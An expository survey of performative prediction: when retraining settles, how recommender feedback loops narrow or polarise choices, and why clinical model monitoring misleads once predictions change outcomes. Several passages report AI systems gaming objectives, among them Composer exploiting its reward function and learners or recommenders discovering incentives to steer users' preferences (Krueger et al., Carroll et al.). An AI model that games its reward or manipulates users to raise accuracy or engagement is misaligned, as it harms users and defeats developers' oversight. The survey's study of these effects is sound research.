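Retraining can fail to settle if any one of the conditions is missing. Suppose a published forecast θ moves an outcome to 1 + εθ, and the forecaster retrains on the result each time. With ε = 1.5, the forecasts keep growing: 0, 1, 2.5, 4.75. If the effect is self-defeating, with −1.5 in place of 1.5, they swing more and more widely: 0, 1, −0.5, 1.75, −1.625. The bound describes the worst case, so a real model beyond it may still settle, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

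Decisions with a cutoff cause a more practical difficulty. In another of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least 1/2 and 1 if it is lower. Retraining therefore switches the prediction between 1 and 0 forever, and no stable model exists. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of schools that offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. Earlier research found that graduation rates in Wisconsin jumped at the cutoff. A tiny change in the model's weights can move a student across it and change how the school treats them, so no finite ε bounds the effect.

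Cleverer algorithms cannot easily replace retraining either. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that even an approximately stable model is hard to find when εβ/γ is just above 1. The problem is PPAD-complete, so it is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, and computer scientists do not expect an efficient method for doing that. This holds even with squared error and data that shift linearly with the model's weights. A developer could increase γ by penalizing large weights, but Anagnostides and colleagues warn that this may remove the meaningful solutions.

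### Stability without weak influence

Farina and Perdomo avoid these obstacles by letting the developer choose at random among several models. Such a mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data the mixture produced. They prove that any "no-regret" learning method leads to a stable mixture, however people react. A method has no regret if its average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight.

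Keeping old data can steady a loop that would otherwise swing from one extreme to the other, as the cutoff example shows. If the developer retrains on all the data collected so far, instead of only the latest batch, an initial prediction of 0 is followed by 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7, and so on. The predictions keep changing, but they approach 1/2, and a random choice among them becomes almost stable.

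This guarantee is weaker than it may sound because it compares the mixture with alternatives on data that the mixture has already influenced. It does not account for how those alternatives would have influenced people. A stable mixture can still steer users as much as the optimal coin model does.

Finding one may also take many releases. Farina and Perdomo's *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) notes that a large platform might release a new model only a few dozen times a year. Their faster method, for convex losses, needs a number of releases roughly proportional to *d* log(1/*a*), where *d* is the number of weights and *a* is the permitted error. They also show that, when *a* is small, no method can do much better in the worst case. That many releases may be practical for a credit score with 20 weights, but not for a language model with a trillion.

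If the older conditions hold, the developer can average the weights of the mixture to get one stable model, even when εβ/γ is exactly 1. But Farina and Perdomo describe the restrictions on a model's influence as "necessary in theory, yet patently false in practice".

### Effects that build up over time

The basic theory assumes that people respond to each model as if it were the first. This assumption fits a navigation app if drivers choose their route from scratch each day, but it fits habits, skills and tastes less well. "Stateful" versions of the theory let the data depend on earlier models too. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe one version, by Brown and colleagues, in which retraining still converges under a broader sensitivity condition. Farina and Perdomo extend their own result on mixtures to data that depend on the whole history of releases.

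A slow version of the coin example shows why this matters for monitoring. Suppose the website replaces θ = 0 with θ = 0.1, and each week people move a tenth of the remaining way towards their full reaction. The click rate in the first group will eventually rise from 60% to 63%, but it reaches only 60.3% after one week and about 62% after ten. A developer who retrains weekly would replace the model long before its full effect appeared, and the later data would mix the effects of many models.

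### Steering and the power to steer

Some methods look for the optimal model directly. One releases slightly different versions, compares their performative risk and moves in the direction that lowers it. It can stop short of the optimum, because the performative risk may have several low points even when the loss has only one. Another explores more widely, using the data from each release to rule out models that would do badly. A third builds a mathematical model of how people react and uses it to calculate the best θ. The result depends on that model, but Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that even a somewhat wrong one can do better than the alternatives when data are scarce.

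Under all of these methods, a model scores better if it changes people in ways that make them easier to predict. The first two also require experiments on users. A regulator might therefore be more concerned about a developer that seeks the optimum than about one that simply retrains, although the former will report lower errors.

Performative power measures how much room a company has to steer. For a set of users U and a set F of changes that the company could make to its algorithm, it is

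P = max<sub>*f*∈F</sub> (1/|U|) Σ<sub>*u*∈U</sub> E[ dist(*z*(*u*), *z*<sub>*f*</sub>(*u*)) ].

Here *z*(*u*) is user *u*'s current data, *z*<sub>*f*</sub>(*u*) is what those data would be after change *f*, and "dist" is a chosen measure of the difference. (The original definition uses a supremum, a slight generalisation of the maximum.) Power is therefore the largest average change in users' behaviour that the company could cause. Under suitable conditions, it also limits how much a company can lower its error by steering. In a simple economic model, power is greatest for a monopoly, rises with personalisation, and falls to zero when two companies offer perfect substitutes.

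An investigator can get a lower limit on this power by testing a single change, without knowing anything about the weights. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give an example based on a browser-extension experiment, in which consistently moving a top search result down cut its traffic by as much as 66%. Suppose a shopping site gets 80% of its search visitors from Google, 70% of these arrive when the site ranks in the top two, and the average effect there is four-fifths of 66%. Google could then influence about 30% of the site's traffic (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66 ≈ 0.30). The market shares are hypothetical, but the method would work with measured ones.

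*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) proposes that organisations judge a model by both the strength of its influence and the severity of the result. A strong effect on which of two similar songs people hear may need less oversight than a weak effect on who gets a loan.

### Errors that carry over between rounds

Developers see only a sample of the distribution D(θ). Chance errors in one round change the released model, which changes the next round's data. Ordinary margins of error don't account for this. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) derives valid confidence regions for repeated retraining, and an expanded paper of the same name (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) extends them to models that developers adjust by small gradient steps.

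With *n* records per round, the variance of the weights is approximately V<sub>*t*</sub>/*n*, where

V<sub>*t*+1</sub> = ∇G V<sub>*t*</sub> ∇G<sup>T</sup> + Σ<sub>*t*</sub>.

Σ<sub>*t*</sub> is the ordinary sampling error of the current round. The other term is the error inherited from earlier rounds, and ∇G measures how strongly a change in one model affects the next. For a model with a single weight, ∇G is a number *g*. If the sampling error is the same each round, V settles at Σ/(1 − *g*²). In the coin example, *g* is 0.3, so inherited error widens the correct margin by only about 5%. If *g* were 0.9, the correct margin would be 2.3 times as wide, and a nominal 95% interval that ignored inherited error would be right only about 61% of the time.

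Gao and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated lending market, with 2,000 new records per round and 10,000 repetitions. Under mild feedback, the ordinary intervals performed almost as well as the corrected ones. Under stronger feedback they did worse, because they left out the error inherited from earlier rounds. An interval from a single round of training usually covered the next model but often missed the stable model that the loop eventually reaches, so early error bars can mislead anyone trying to predict the final result.

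The corrected intervals require an estimate of how the data change with the weights. Unless the developer already knows this, Gao and colleagues' method collects extra data from slightly altered models, one model per weight. Li and colleagues suggest trying slightly different prices in different local markets, which is reasonable for a policy with a few adjustable numbers, such as the two in their simulation.

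*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) addresses the same noise by averaging the later models in a sequence, after a short period for the loop to stabilise. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) covers several developers whose models affect one another's data. In that setting, *The Reflexivity Threshold* (2026) shows that if every retraining misses its ideal result by at most *h*, the models end up within *h*/(1 − α) of equilibrium, where α is the fraction of that distance left after an error-free round. This limit is about 1.4*h* when α = 0.3 and 20*h* when α = 0.95.

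### Do the assumptions hold for large neural networks?

Neural networks mostly do not satisfy the assumptions that the loss is strongly convex and that distance between weights measures influence. An engineer can swap two units in the same layer, along with their connections, and get different weights that compute exactly the same function. The loss therefore has many equally low points, so it is not strongly convex. Distance between weights is also a poor guide to influence, because two networks with very different weights may give users identical outputs, while a small change to a few weights may alter what millions of people see.

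Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, address much of this by treating the data as dependent on the model's predictions instead of on its weights. This lets them prove convergence without requiring the loss to be convex in the weights. Their theory still assumes that people respond smoothly to predictions, which rules out sharp cutoffs, and that each retraining finds the best network for the current data, which engineers cannot guarantee for a large network.

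Developers usually adjust the existing weights instead of retraining from scratch. Cursor does this every five hours. For smooth, strongly convex losses, Perdomo and colleagues prove that a single gradient step per release also leads to the stable model if the model's influence on its data is weak enough. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare releasing after every small update ("greedy" deployment) with making many updates privately before each release ("lazy" deployment). Greedy deployment works particularly well when the model has little influence, and lazy deployment converges faster when it has more. This qualifies ByteDance's conclusion that updates should be as frequent as possible, which it tested by replaying a fixed set of clicks that the model's updates could not affect.

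Cursor's loop also departs from the theory because its staff changed the reward function when Composer exploited it, whereas the theorems assume that the loss stays the same. Language models can also learn from text that earlier models wrote. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite a proof that retraining generative models in this way converges if the share of generated data is small enough. Gao and colleagues do test a language model system, but the part that learns is a router, which determines which responses the system samples.

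The evidence is also thin. Perdomo and colleagues' credit-scoring experiment used real financial records but simulated how applicants would react to the model, and Gao and colleagues simulated reactions too. No one can currently calculate εβ/γ for a model like Composer, so we cannot use the theorems to predict whether its loop will settle. The definitions still apply to it, because any model that influences its users has a performative risk, which can differ from its error in a test.

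### What a pre-release test can show

Before release, a developer can test a new model only on data that earlier models helped produce. The coin example shows three ways such tests can mislead.

| Model in service (θ) | Its current error | New model (θ) | New model's error in the test | New model's error after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.1 | 0.240 | 0.234 |
| 0.143 | 0.2296 | 0.25 | 0.2411 | 0.2250 |
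| 0.25 | 0.2250 | 0.175 | 0.2194 | 0.2273 |

In the first row, the test overestimates the error, but the decision to release is still right. In the second, the test leads the developer to reject a model that would have had a lower error. In the third, the developer retrains the optimal model and the test shows an improvement, but the error rises after release. More test data would not help in any of these cases, because the figures already assume unlimited data.

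Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a limit on how far a test can be too optimistic, and the same reasoning limits how far it can be too pessimistic. The error after release differs from the error in the test by at most

*L*ε‖θ′ − θ‖,

where θ is the model that produced the test data and θ′ is the new one. The coin reaches this limit in every row. A pre-release test is therefore most reliable when the model has little influence or the update is small. This is a point in favour of frequent updates, provided that each one is small and the test uses data from the latest model. It also means that a test score needs an estimate of influence beside it, which for a large network would have to come from experiments such as those that measure performative power.

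The theory undermines only tests that predict how well a model will work from people's behaviour, such as click rates, acceptance rates and loan defaults. It does not undermine a test of whether a chatbot gives dangerous instructions in reply to a fixed set of questions, because the result depends on the chatbot's weights and not on how the public would respond to its release.

A limited trial can reveal some of a model's influence before full release, but a small group may react differently from the whole population. If 1% of drivers follow an app to a quiet road, the road stays quiet and the app's prediction looks correct, but if everyone follows it, the road is jammed. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies this gap between a sample and the population. In the paper's worst case, the model's predictions "deceptively" come true in the sample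 but fail in the population. The paper also finds that the more a model changes the world, the less its developer can learn from the data.

Even a full release would not show a regulator how using a model compares with using none. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that Perdomo and colleagues' framework has no case in which nobody uses a model, so it can compare one released model with another but cannot define the effect of deploying a model in the first place. Measuring that effect requires data from people the model does not affect, ideally collected before its first release.

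## What have feedback loops done in recommender systems?

Recommender systems have an unusually direct feedback loop. The system chooses a few items from thousands, users can click only on what they see, and their clicks train the next version. In simulations, this loop makes users' choices more alike and can drive their interests to extremes. Experiments that changed real users' feeds found little or no effect on political attitudes, but they did not isolate the effect of retraining.

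### Biased data, narrower choice and changed users

Suppose a music site has two songs, A and B, and half of all listeners would play whichever one the site offered them. The site offers A to 900 listeners and B to 100, so A gets 450 plays and B gets 50. A model that learns from play counts will treat A as nine times as popular.

The data are biased because they reflect what the site offered as well as what listeners like. If the next version offers A to even more people, listeners also have less to choose from. The audience may change too, because hearing A repeatedly makes people like it more or because fans of B leave the site.

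These effects need different remedies, since correcting the play counts would not help a listener whose taste had already changed. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) use "filter bubble" for the system's limited selection and "echo chamber" for the effect of repeated exposure on a person's interests. *When Predictions Shape Reality* describes another loop, in which a group that the system serves badly can shrink in the data with each round of training until it disappears.

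### Homogenisation with fixed tastes

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated 100 users whose tastes never changed, so any effect had to come from the data or from what the system offered. Ten new items appeared at each step, and each user chose one item based on how much they expected to like it and its place in the list. The simulation covered four common recommendation methods, a random recommender, and an ideal recommender given users' true tastes.

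In one version, each model trained once, after 50 steps, and then ran for another 50. In the other, it trained after ten steps and retrained at each of the remaining 90. Chaney and her co-authors used the Jaccard index to measure how similar two users' choices were. The index is the number of items both users chose divided by the number either chose. If two people choose ten items each and have five in common, it is 5/15, or 0.33. People with similar tastes should get similar recommendations, so the researchers compared the overlap under each model with the overlap under the ideal recommender.

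After a single round of training, users became slightly more alike than they should have been, but this excess similarity then faded. With repeated training, it kept growing, and users did not like their choices correspondingly more. The users who lost the most satisfaction tended to be those whose choices had become most like their nearest neighbour's.

*T-RECS* (2021), a paper presenting a simulation tool, rebuilt this experiment from the published description and ran it 400 times for each method. It again found much more homogenisation with repeated training. A coding error or an unlucky run is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but the replication shares the original's assumptions about how people choose. The comparison also does not perfectly isolate the effect of retraining, because in the rebuilt version a model trained once could recommend only items from the start-up period,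 while a retrained model could also recommend newer ones.

### Variety for one person and for everyone

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, ran simulations based on Amazon purchases. In these simulations, recommendations made each person's purchases more varied by spreading them more evenly, but reduced variety across the population by concentrating total demand on fewer products.

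The same group then questioned half of that finding in *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026). They retrained eight recommenders every month for two simulated years, using data from 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 listeners on the music service Last.fm. They varied the adoption rate, which is the probability that a user picks from the recommended list instead of choosing independently. They measured variety with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when someone's consumption is spread equally over the items they use and approaches 1 when nearly all of it goes to one item.

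At the end of the two years, users with higher adoption rates mostly had more even consumption, especially on Last.fm. But when Barlacchi and colleagues followed users over time, consumption became less even at every adoption rate. They conclude that the gain in variety is illusory.

That conclusion goes too far. The decline also appeared at an adoption rate of zero, where simulated users ignore the recommender, so the recommender cannot have caused it there. A more likely cause is the rule for independent choices, which drew 80% of the candidates from items that were already popular or that the user had chosen before. Isolating the recommender's effect requires comparing people who follow it with people who don't at the same date, and in that comparison, consumption was more even among those who followed it. But a lower Gini coefficient doesn't prove that people explored more, because someone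 who divides their listening equally between two artists gets the lowest possible score.

The evidence on collective demand is more convincing because the outcome did depend on adoption. With one method, SpectralCF, the Gini coefficient for all Amazon purchases rose from 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations to 0.95 when everybody did. The average overlap between customers more than doubled under three of the eight methods. On Last.fm, the overlap rose by at most 15%, and one method slightly reduced it. The effect therefore depends heavily on the algorithm and catalogue, so a finding about one recommender is weak evidence about another.

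### When interests run to extremes

Chaney and her co-authors held tastes fixed, whereas Jiang and colleagues asked what happens if exposure changes them. In the simplest version of their model, a person's interest μ in an item changes each time the system shows it:

μ<sub>*t*+1</sub> = (1 + *k*)μ<sub>*t*</sub> + *b*

Here *k* is the strength of reinforcement and *b* is a constant drift. With *b* = 0 and an initial interest of 1, if *k* is 0.1, interest reaches 2.6 after ten showings and about 14,000 after 100. If *k* is −0.1, as when people tire of a song, interest falls to 0.35 after ten showings and tends to zero.

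Jiang and colleagues call a user's interest in an item "degenerate" if it moves arbitrarily far from its starting point. They prove that this happens under mild conditions if the system keeps showing the item. Interest must always have some chance of rising when it is above a certain level, and some chance of falling when it is below that level. Interest that wandered up and down at random would also qualify, so this definition is a poor test of harm. Their stronger definition requires interest to move without limit in one direction and not return, and to prove this they assume a steady average push away from the middle.

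They then simulated a user who saw five of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. A click strengthened the user's interest in some items and weakened it in others, and ignoring an item had the opposite effect. Every method except random recommendation quickly narrowed to the five items with the strongest reinforcement. A recommender in that position may be performatively stable, meaning that retraining it on the data its recommendations produce would not change those recommendations.

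In the simulation, the recommender that knew the user's current interests exactly drove those interests to extremes faster than two algorithms that learned by trial and error. Better prediction can therefore make the feedback loop worse. But the theorems and the simulation assume that exposure reinforces interest, and the work does not measure how many real interests behave that way.

### Systems that learn to change their users

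*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines when a system learns to improve its accuracy by steering people, as the optimal model in the coin example did. The paper calls an incentive hidden if it exists but the system does not act on it, and shows that changing the training procedure can reveal such an incentive.

In one test, a learner plays a game against its own previous move. Cooperating loses it half a point now and earns it one point in the next round. Its training counts only the current round, so it should never cooperate, and ordinary learners almost never did.

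Krueger and his co-authors then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that happened to cooperate scored better later, so the selection step kept them and cooperation often spread, although nobody had trained any of them to look ahead. Q-learning, another common method, sometimes cooperated even without a selection step. In three of five runs, it settled on cooperating 80% to 90% of the time, even with its planning horizon set to a single round.

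They also built a toy news recommender in which seeing a story raised users' interest in its topic, and users who disliked the top story used the service less. With population-based training, which selects among models by performance, accuracy rose faster, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. The simulation was designed to produce these shifts, so the experiment shows only that selection can amplify them. When compared at equal accuracy, population-based training caused more shift than ordinary training only above about 60% accuracy, which suggests that tests on weak models may not reveal the problem.

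A company that tries several versions of a recommender and keeps whichever has the best engagement after a month may also be selecting over a longer period than the models' training covers. Krueger and colleagues did not study such a company, but their result means that an auditor who reads only the training objective could miss an incentive created by how the company picks releases.

### Estimating the shift in advance

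*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes that developers predict a recommender's effect on users before releasing it. Developers would train a neural network on records of what earlier systems offered and what users chose. The network infers each user's changing preferences, and developers can then simulate how those preferences would develop under a new recommender.

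The developer also needs a way to judge the change. Carroll and colleagues score the items a person chooses by the person's current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. They treat random recommendations as an approximation to having no recommender. A system that increases engagement by changing people's preferences will do well on the first score and badly on the other two.

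They tested this on simulated users, comparing a recommender that maximised immediate engagement with two that planned ahead using reinforcement learning. The table gives total scores when the recommenders trained directly on these users.

| Items judged by | Immediate engagement | Long-term engagement | Long-term, all three scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
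| Preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

Recommenders that planned ahead raised engagement, but they changed people's preferences so much that people chose items their earlier selves would not have valued. Training on all three scores reversed this. The last recommender achieved a higher sum of the scores, as expected, since it was trained to maximise that sum, but engagement fell by 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but few companies would accept it voluntarily.

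In practice, a developer would have to rely on the network's estimates. These still ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one, but they put the unpenalised one too high, at 8.91 when the true sum was 6.33. A reviewer could therefore use such estimates more safely for comparing designs than for deciding whether one design meets a fixed limit. The method also requires an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, and Carroll and colleagues tested it in a setting they had deliberately built to reward manipulation.

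### What happened when researchers changed real feeds

The evidence from real platforms is mixed. Some researchers audit a platform by following its recommendations, often with automated accounts, and recording what it offers. Barlacchi and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Ribeiro and colleagues that found increased exposure to extreme content along chains of recommendations. Audits can detect whether a platform's offerings narrow, but they cannot measure the effect on people, because an automated account has no tastes to change.

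Randomised experiments have tested whether changing social media feeds affects political attitudes. Around the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds, and in other experiments reduced reshared posts or posts from like-minded sources. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* that none of these changes detectably affected polarisation. In 2026, Gauthier and colleagues reported that switching people between the algorithmic and chronological feeds on X had mixed effects on political opinions but did not alter hostility between the parties.

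Piccardi and colleagues (2025) did find an effect when they used a browser extension to move hostile political posts down people's feeds on X. After ten days, the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other, each rated from 0 to 100, had narrowed by 2.1 points.

Stray and colleagues extended this technique to Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 election. They assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives, such as one that promoted constructive posts and demoted insults. Across all five, the gap between the parties narrowed by about 1.5 points, and a broader index of polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. Stray and colleagues equate the 1.5 points to about two and a half years of the average rise in US polarisation, but it is a small change in any one person. Only three of the ten outcomes they had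 chosen in advance changed significantly, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

These results are compatible with the simulations because the simulations mostly measured what people consumed, while the experiments measured what they thought of political opponents. A feed could make people's reading more alike without making them angrier. The experiments also changed only a few people's feeds and left the rest of each platform unchanged. Stray and colleagues say that their design cannot estimate what would happen if a platform changed everyone's feed and the people who write posts adapted.

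None of these experiments varied how often a model retrained or whose clicks it learned from. The extension in the 2024 experiment reordered, removed or added to the top 30 to 50 posts that a platform's own model had already selected. To measure the effect of retraining, a platform would have to divide its users into separate groups, retrain one group's model on that group's clicks and keep another group's model fixed.

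### An experiment with a live loop

D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues came closer to testing the loop in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025). They recruited 1,534 Americans and showed them lists of ten news articles about the same event, from outlets across the political spectrum. Each person clicked on one article and could then like or share it. These choices changed the order in which later participants saw the articles.

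In the neutral version, everyone shared one ranking and each click added one point. In the other version, left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning participants had separate rankings, and a like or share added 100 points. People with extreme views liked or shared about half of the articles they clicked on, compared with 30% to 40% for others, so their clicks were worth about 50 points on average, against 31 to 41 for everyone else. The articles they favoured rose up the list, where more moderate people on the same side saw them first.

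The personalised version increased clicks on extreme articles from the participant's own side by about 20%, mostly by drawing clicks away from centrist articles. This effect is large compared with those in the field experiments, but the experiment measured clicks in an artificial setting, not lasting attitudes. It also changed personalisation and the reward for engagement together. Only the accompanying simulations separate the two, and in them personalisation accounts for more of the effect. Each version had only three independent rankings per topic, so there is limited evidence on how much the result depends on chance early clicks.

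The ranking was a running count of points, with no model to retrain. This case still shows that a feedback loop can shift what people read within about 250 clicks even if the algorithm never changes, as with the frozen score in the prosecutor's office.

### Exploration, reweighting and holdout groups

Developers can weaken the loop by showing some items at random. This produces data about items that the model would not otherwise recommend, but it also gives users some recommendations they don't want. But when Jiang and colleagues added a little noise to the recommender that had access to users' interests, those interests became extreme faster, because the noise helped the recommender find the items with the strongest reinforcement. Larger amounts of noise slowed the process.

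Even purely random recommendations eventually drove users' interests to extremes when the catalogue was fixed. In the simulations, the best remedy was to keep exploring while also adding new items to the catalogue, so that no item had to appear indefinitely. This is easier for a news site, which gets new items anyway, than for a shop with a stable range of products.

Reweighting corrects the data after it has been collected. If the developer knows the probability that each visitor would see an item, it can divide each click by that probability. On the music site, A's 450 plays become 450/0.9 = 500 and B's 50 become 50/0.1 = 500, which correctly shows that listeners like them equally. But each play of B now counts as ten, so the margin of error for B is about four times as wide as for A. Reweighting cannot estimate how much listeners like B if the site never offers it, because B then has no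 plays to reweight.

In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues found that reweighting could both reduce homogenisation and increase users' satisfaction. They advise developers to at least log what the recommender was doing when each click occurred, because the weights can't be calculated later without that record. Reweighting corrects only bias in the data. If repeated exposure has made people prefer A, the corrected figures will accurately show the changed preference.

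A developer can keep a randomly chosen group of users out of the loop to detect changes in the users themselves. Giving this holdout group a random or chronological feed helps measure the recommender's total influence, while giving it a frozen model helps measure the effect of retraining. The people in it may get worse service for months. The group also has to be large, because a simple comparison would need about 21,500 people on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the 0.027 standard deviations in the 2024 experiment. Surveying everyone beforehand reduces that number.

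A holdout group isn't fully isolated either. Its members still see posts by people who tailor them to the main algorithm, and they talk to friends who use it. A frozen model also goes out of date, especially compared with one like ByteDance's Monolith that updates every minute, so a difference between the groups could come from stale recommendations rather than the feedback loop.

Krueger and his co-authors tried to remove the incentive instead, by moving learners between copies of the environment so that no learner benefited from the changes it had caused. The method worked well in their simple tests but failed in the toy news recommender.

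### What a review would have seen

A review before release could have caught the problem in D'Ignazi's experiment. D'Ignazi and colleagues first studied how 432 people responded to randomly ordered lists that did not update. They used those measurements to simulate the feedback loop, and the predictions matched the later experiment well, with a correlation of 0.88 across topics and versions for both extremism and polarisation. The reviewer would have needed the ranking rule, data on how different groups behave, and a simulation in which each round of clicks affected the next.

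An ordinary accuracy test would have missed the feedback loop's effect because it uses a fixed set of past clicks. Chaney and colleagues warn that these tests also favour models similar to the one that produced the data, so a recommender that would widen people's choices may look worse than one that repeats the existing pattern. In their simulation, a reviewer who checked only the effects of the first round of training would have seen mild homogenisation that soon faded.

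A yearly review, such as the audits that the EU's Digital Services Act requires of the largest platforms, would have a better chance of noticing that demand had become concentrated or that users had grown more alike, but reviewers would struggle to find the cause. In Barlacchi and colleagues' simulations, individual consumption became less even over the two years whether or not people followed recommendations, so a reviewer who compared one year with the next would have blamed the recommender for a trend that occurred without it. Reviewers need a holdout group to separate the recommender's effect from such a trend, and the company has to set one up before the year begins.

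## Why can monitoring mislead once a model affects outcomes?

Hospitals, police forces and lenders usually check a model by comparing its predictions with what happened afterwards. But they also act on those predictions, which may prevent the predicted outcome, cause it, or make it impossible to observe. The error rates they calculate can then be badly wrong, and a developer who retrains on the same records builds the mistake into the next model.

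### A good model with bad results

Suppose 100 of a hospital's 1,000 patients will deteriorate if nobody intervenes. A model flags 200 patients, including 80 of those 100. Its sensitivity, the share of real cases it flags, is 80%. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 40%.

Doctors treat the flagged patients and prevent 60 of the 80 cases. The records now contain only 40 deteriorations, 20 among flagged patients despite treatment and 20 among patients the model missed. Observed sensitivity is 20/40, or 50%, and observed precision is 20/200, or 10%. The model is as good as before, but the 60 flagged patients whose deterioration was prevented now count as false alarms. If treatment had prevented all 80 cases, both figures would be zero.

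A prediction is self-defeating if it leads people to prevent the predicted outcome, and self-fulfilling if it leads them to bring that outcome about. Suppose doctors withhold further treatment because they read the flag as a sign that it would be futile, and as a result 60 of the 120 wrongly flagged patients also deteriorate.

| | Nobody acts on the flags | Treatment prevents 60 cases | Withheld care causes 60 cases |
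|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate | 100 | 40 | 160 |
| Flagged patients among them | 80 | 20 | 140 |
| Observed sensitivity | 80% | 50% | 87.5% |
| Observed precision | 40% | 10% | 70% |

Judged by these figures, the hospital that harmed 60 patients has the best model, although all three hospitals use the same one.

The share of unflagged patients who remain well stays the same throughout, at 780 of 800, or 97.5%. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, prove that this figure is safe to monitor if the model affects care only through its alerts. The other figures are not safe to monitor. In their simulations, when a model raised the probability of treatment by 0.16, observed sensitivity differed from its true value by about 40% and observed precision by about 65%.

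### What retraining on these records would teach

In the hospital that treats its flagged patients, their recorded risk is 10% instead of 40%. The 10% estimate is correct for patients who receive an alert and treatment, but a doctor deciding whether to treat someone needs to know the risk without treatment.

The damage depends on how the hospital uses the score. Suppose it sends an alert when predicted risk exceeds 20%, and the retrained model can distinguish only between the flagged and unflagged groups. The flagged group's new estimate of 10% triggers no alerts, so the 60 prevented cases return, and retraining on those records restores the old estimate. Repeated retraining therefore switches the alerts on and off, as in the cutoff examples from performative prediction. If the hospital instead flags the 200 patients at highest risk, the retrained model still ranks the same people highest,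 because 10% is higher than the 2.5% among the unflagged. It would rank the unflagged patients higher only if treatment prevented more than 75 of the 80 cases.

In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*, Vaid and colleagues (2023) simulated such effects with records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. They varied how often doctors followed the models and how well the resulting treatment worked. They held sensitivity at 90%, so any damage to a model's performance appeared as lower specificity, which is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model correctly leaves unflagged.

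- A model predicting death lost 9% to 39% of specificity after one retraining.
- A new model for death lost 8% to 15% if the hospital was already using a model for kidney injury. Preventing kidney injury also prevents some deaths, so the second model learned from records that the first had altered.
- When both models ran at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

The second and third results mean that a developer can't protect a model just by tracking its influence on outcomes. Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that worked in every case.

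Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) studied self-fulfilling predictions in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, using data from 31,269 intensive-care stays. They assumed that if a model wrongly predicts death and the doctor believes it, the patient receives palliative care and dies, so the prediction is recorded as correct. After each update, they reset the alert threshold so that the false positive rate, the share of would-be survivors whom the model flags, appeared to be 20%. On clean test data, the real rate kept rising, while the AUC, which depends only on how the model ranks patients, remained steady.

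Yearly retraining performed better than a model frozen after 1997 without feedback, but worse with it. The false positive rate rose fastest when each update used only the newest data, and more slowly when updates also included the original training data, which suggests a risk for online learning. It also tended to rise more slowly if doctors sometimes overruled the model. Adam and colleagues describe this scenario as a worst case, since few real doctors would follow every prediction and few false alarms would be fatal.

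Retraining can work well when the model has not influenced the data. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* replayed emergency visits from 2018 to 2023 and found that retraining every six months raised average AUC from 87.5% to 89.3%. As with the clicks that ByteDance replayed, predictions could not affect these records, so the same schedule may not be safe in a hospital that acts on the model's output.

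### Accurate models that harm patients

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, give an example that requires no error by the model. A hospital wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with terminal cancer, because of its side effects. It predicts six-month survival from how fast each tumour is growing and treats only the patients with the best outlook, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the people it helps most.

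In a simple example, 70 of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours survive six months with treatment. Of 100 patients with fast-growing tumours, 50 survive six months with treatment and 30 without it. When the new policy withholds treatment from the fast-growing group, 20 fewer patients survive six months, but the model's AUC rises from 60% to 70% because survival now differs more between the two groups.

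A higher AUC can therefore be a good or bad sign. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out which it is in a simple setting where the model uses one yes-or-no feature and the hospital previously treated everyone or no one.

| Whom the hospital treats under the model | Whom it treated before | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients | No one | Harm | Benefit |
| High-risk patients | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
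| Patients with a good outlook | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good outlook | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |

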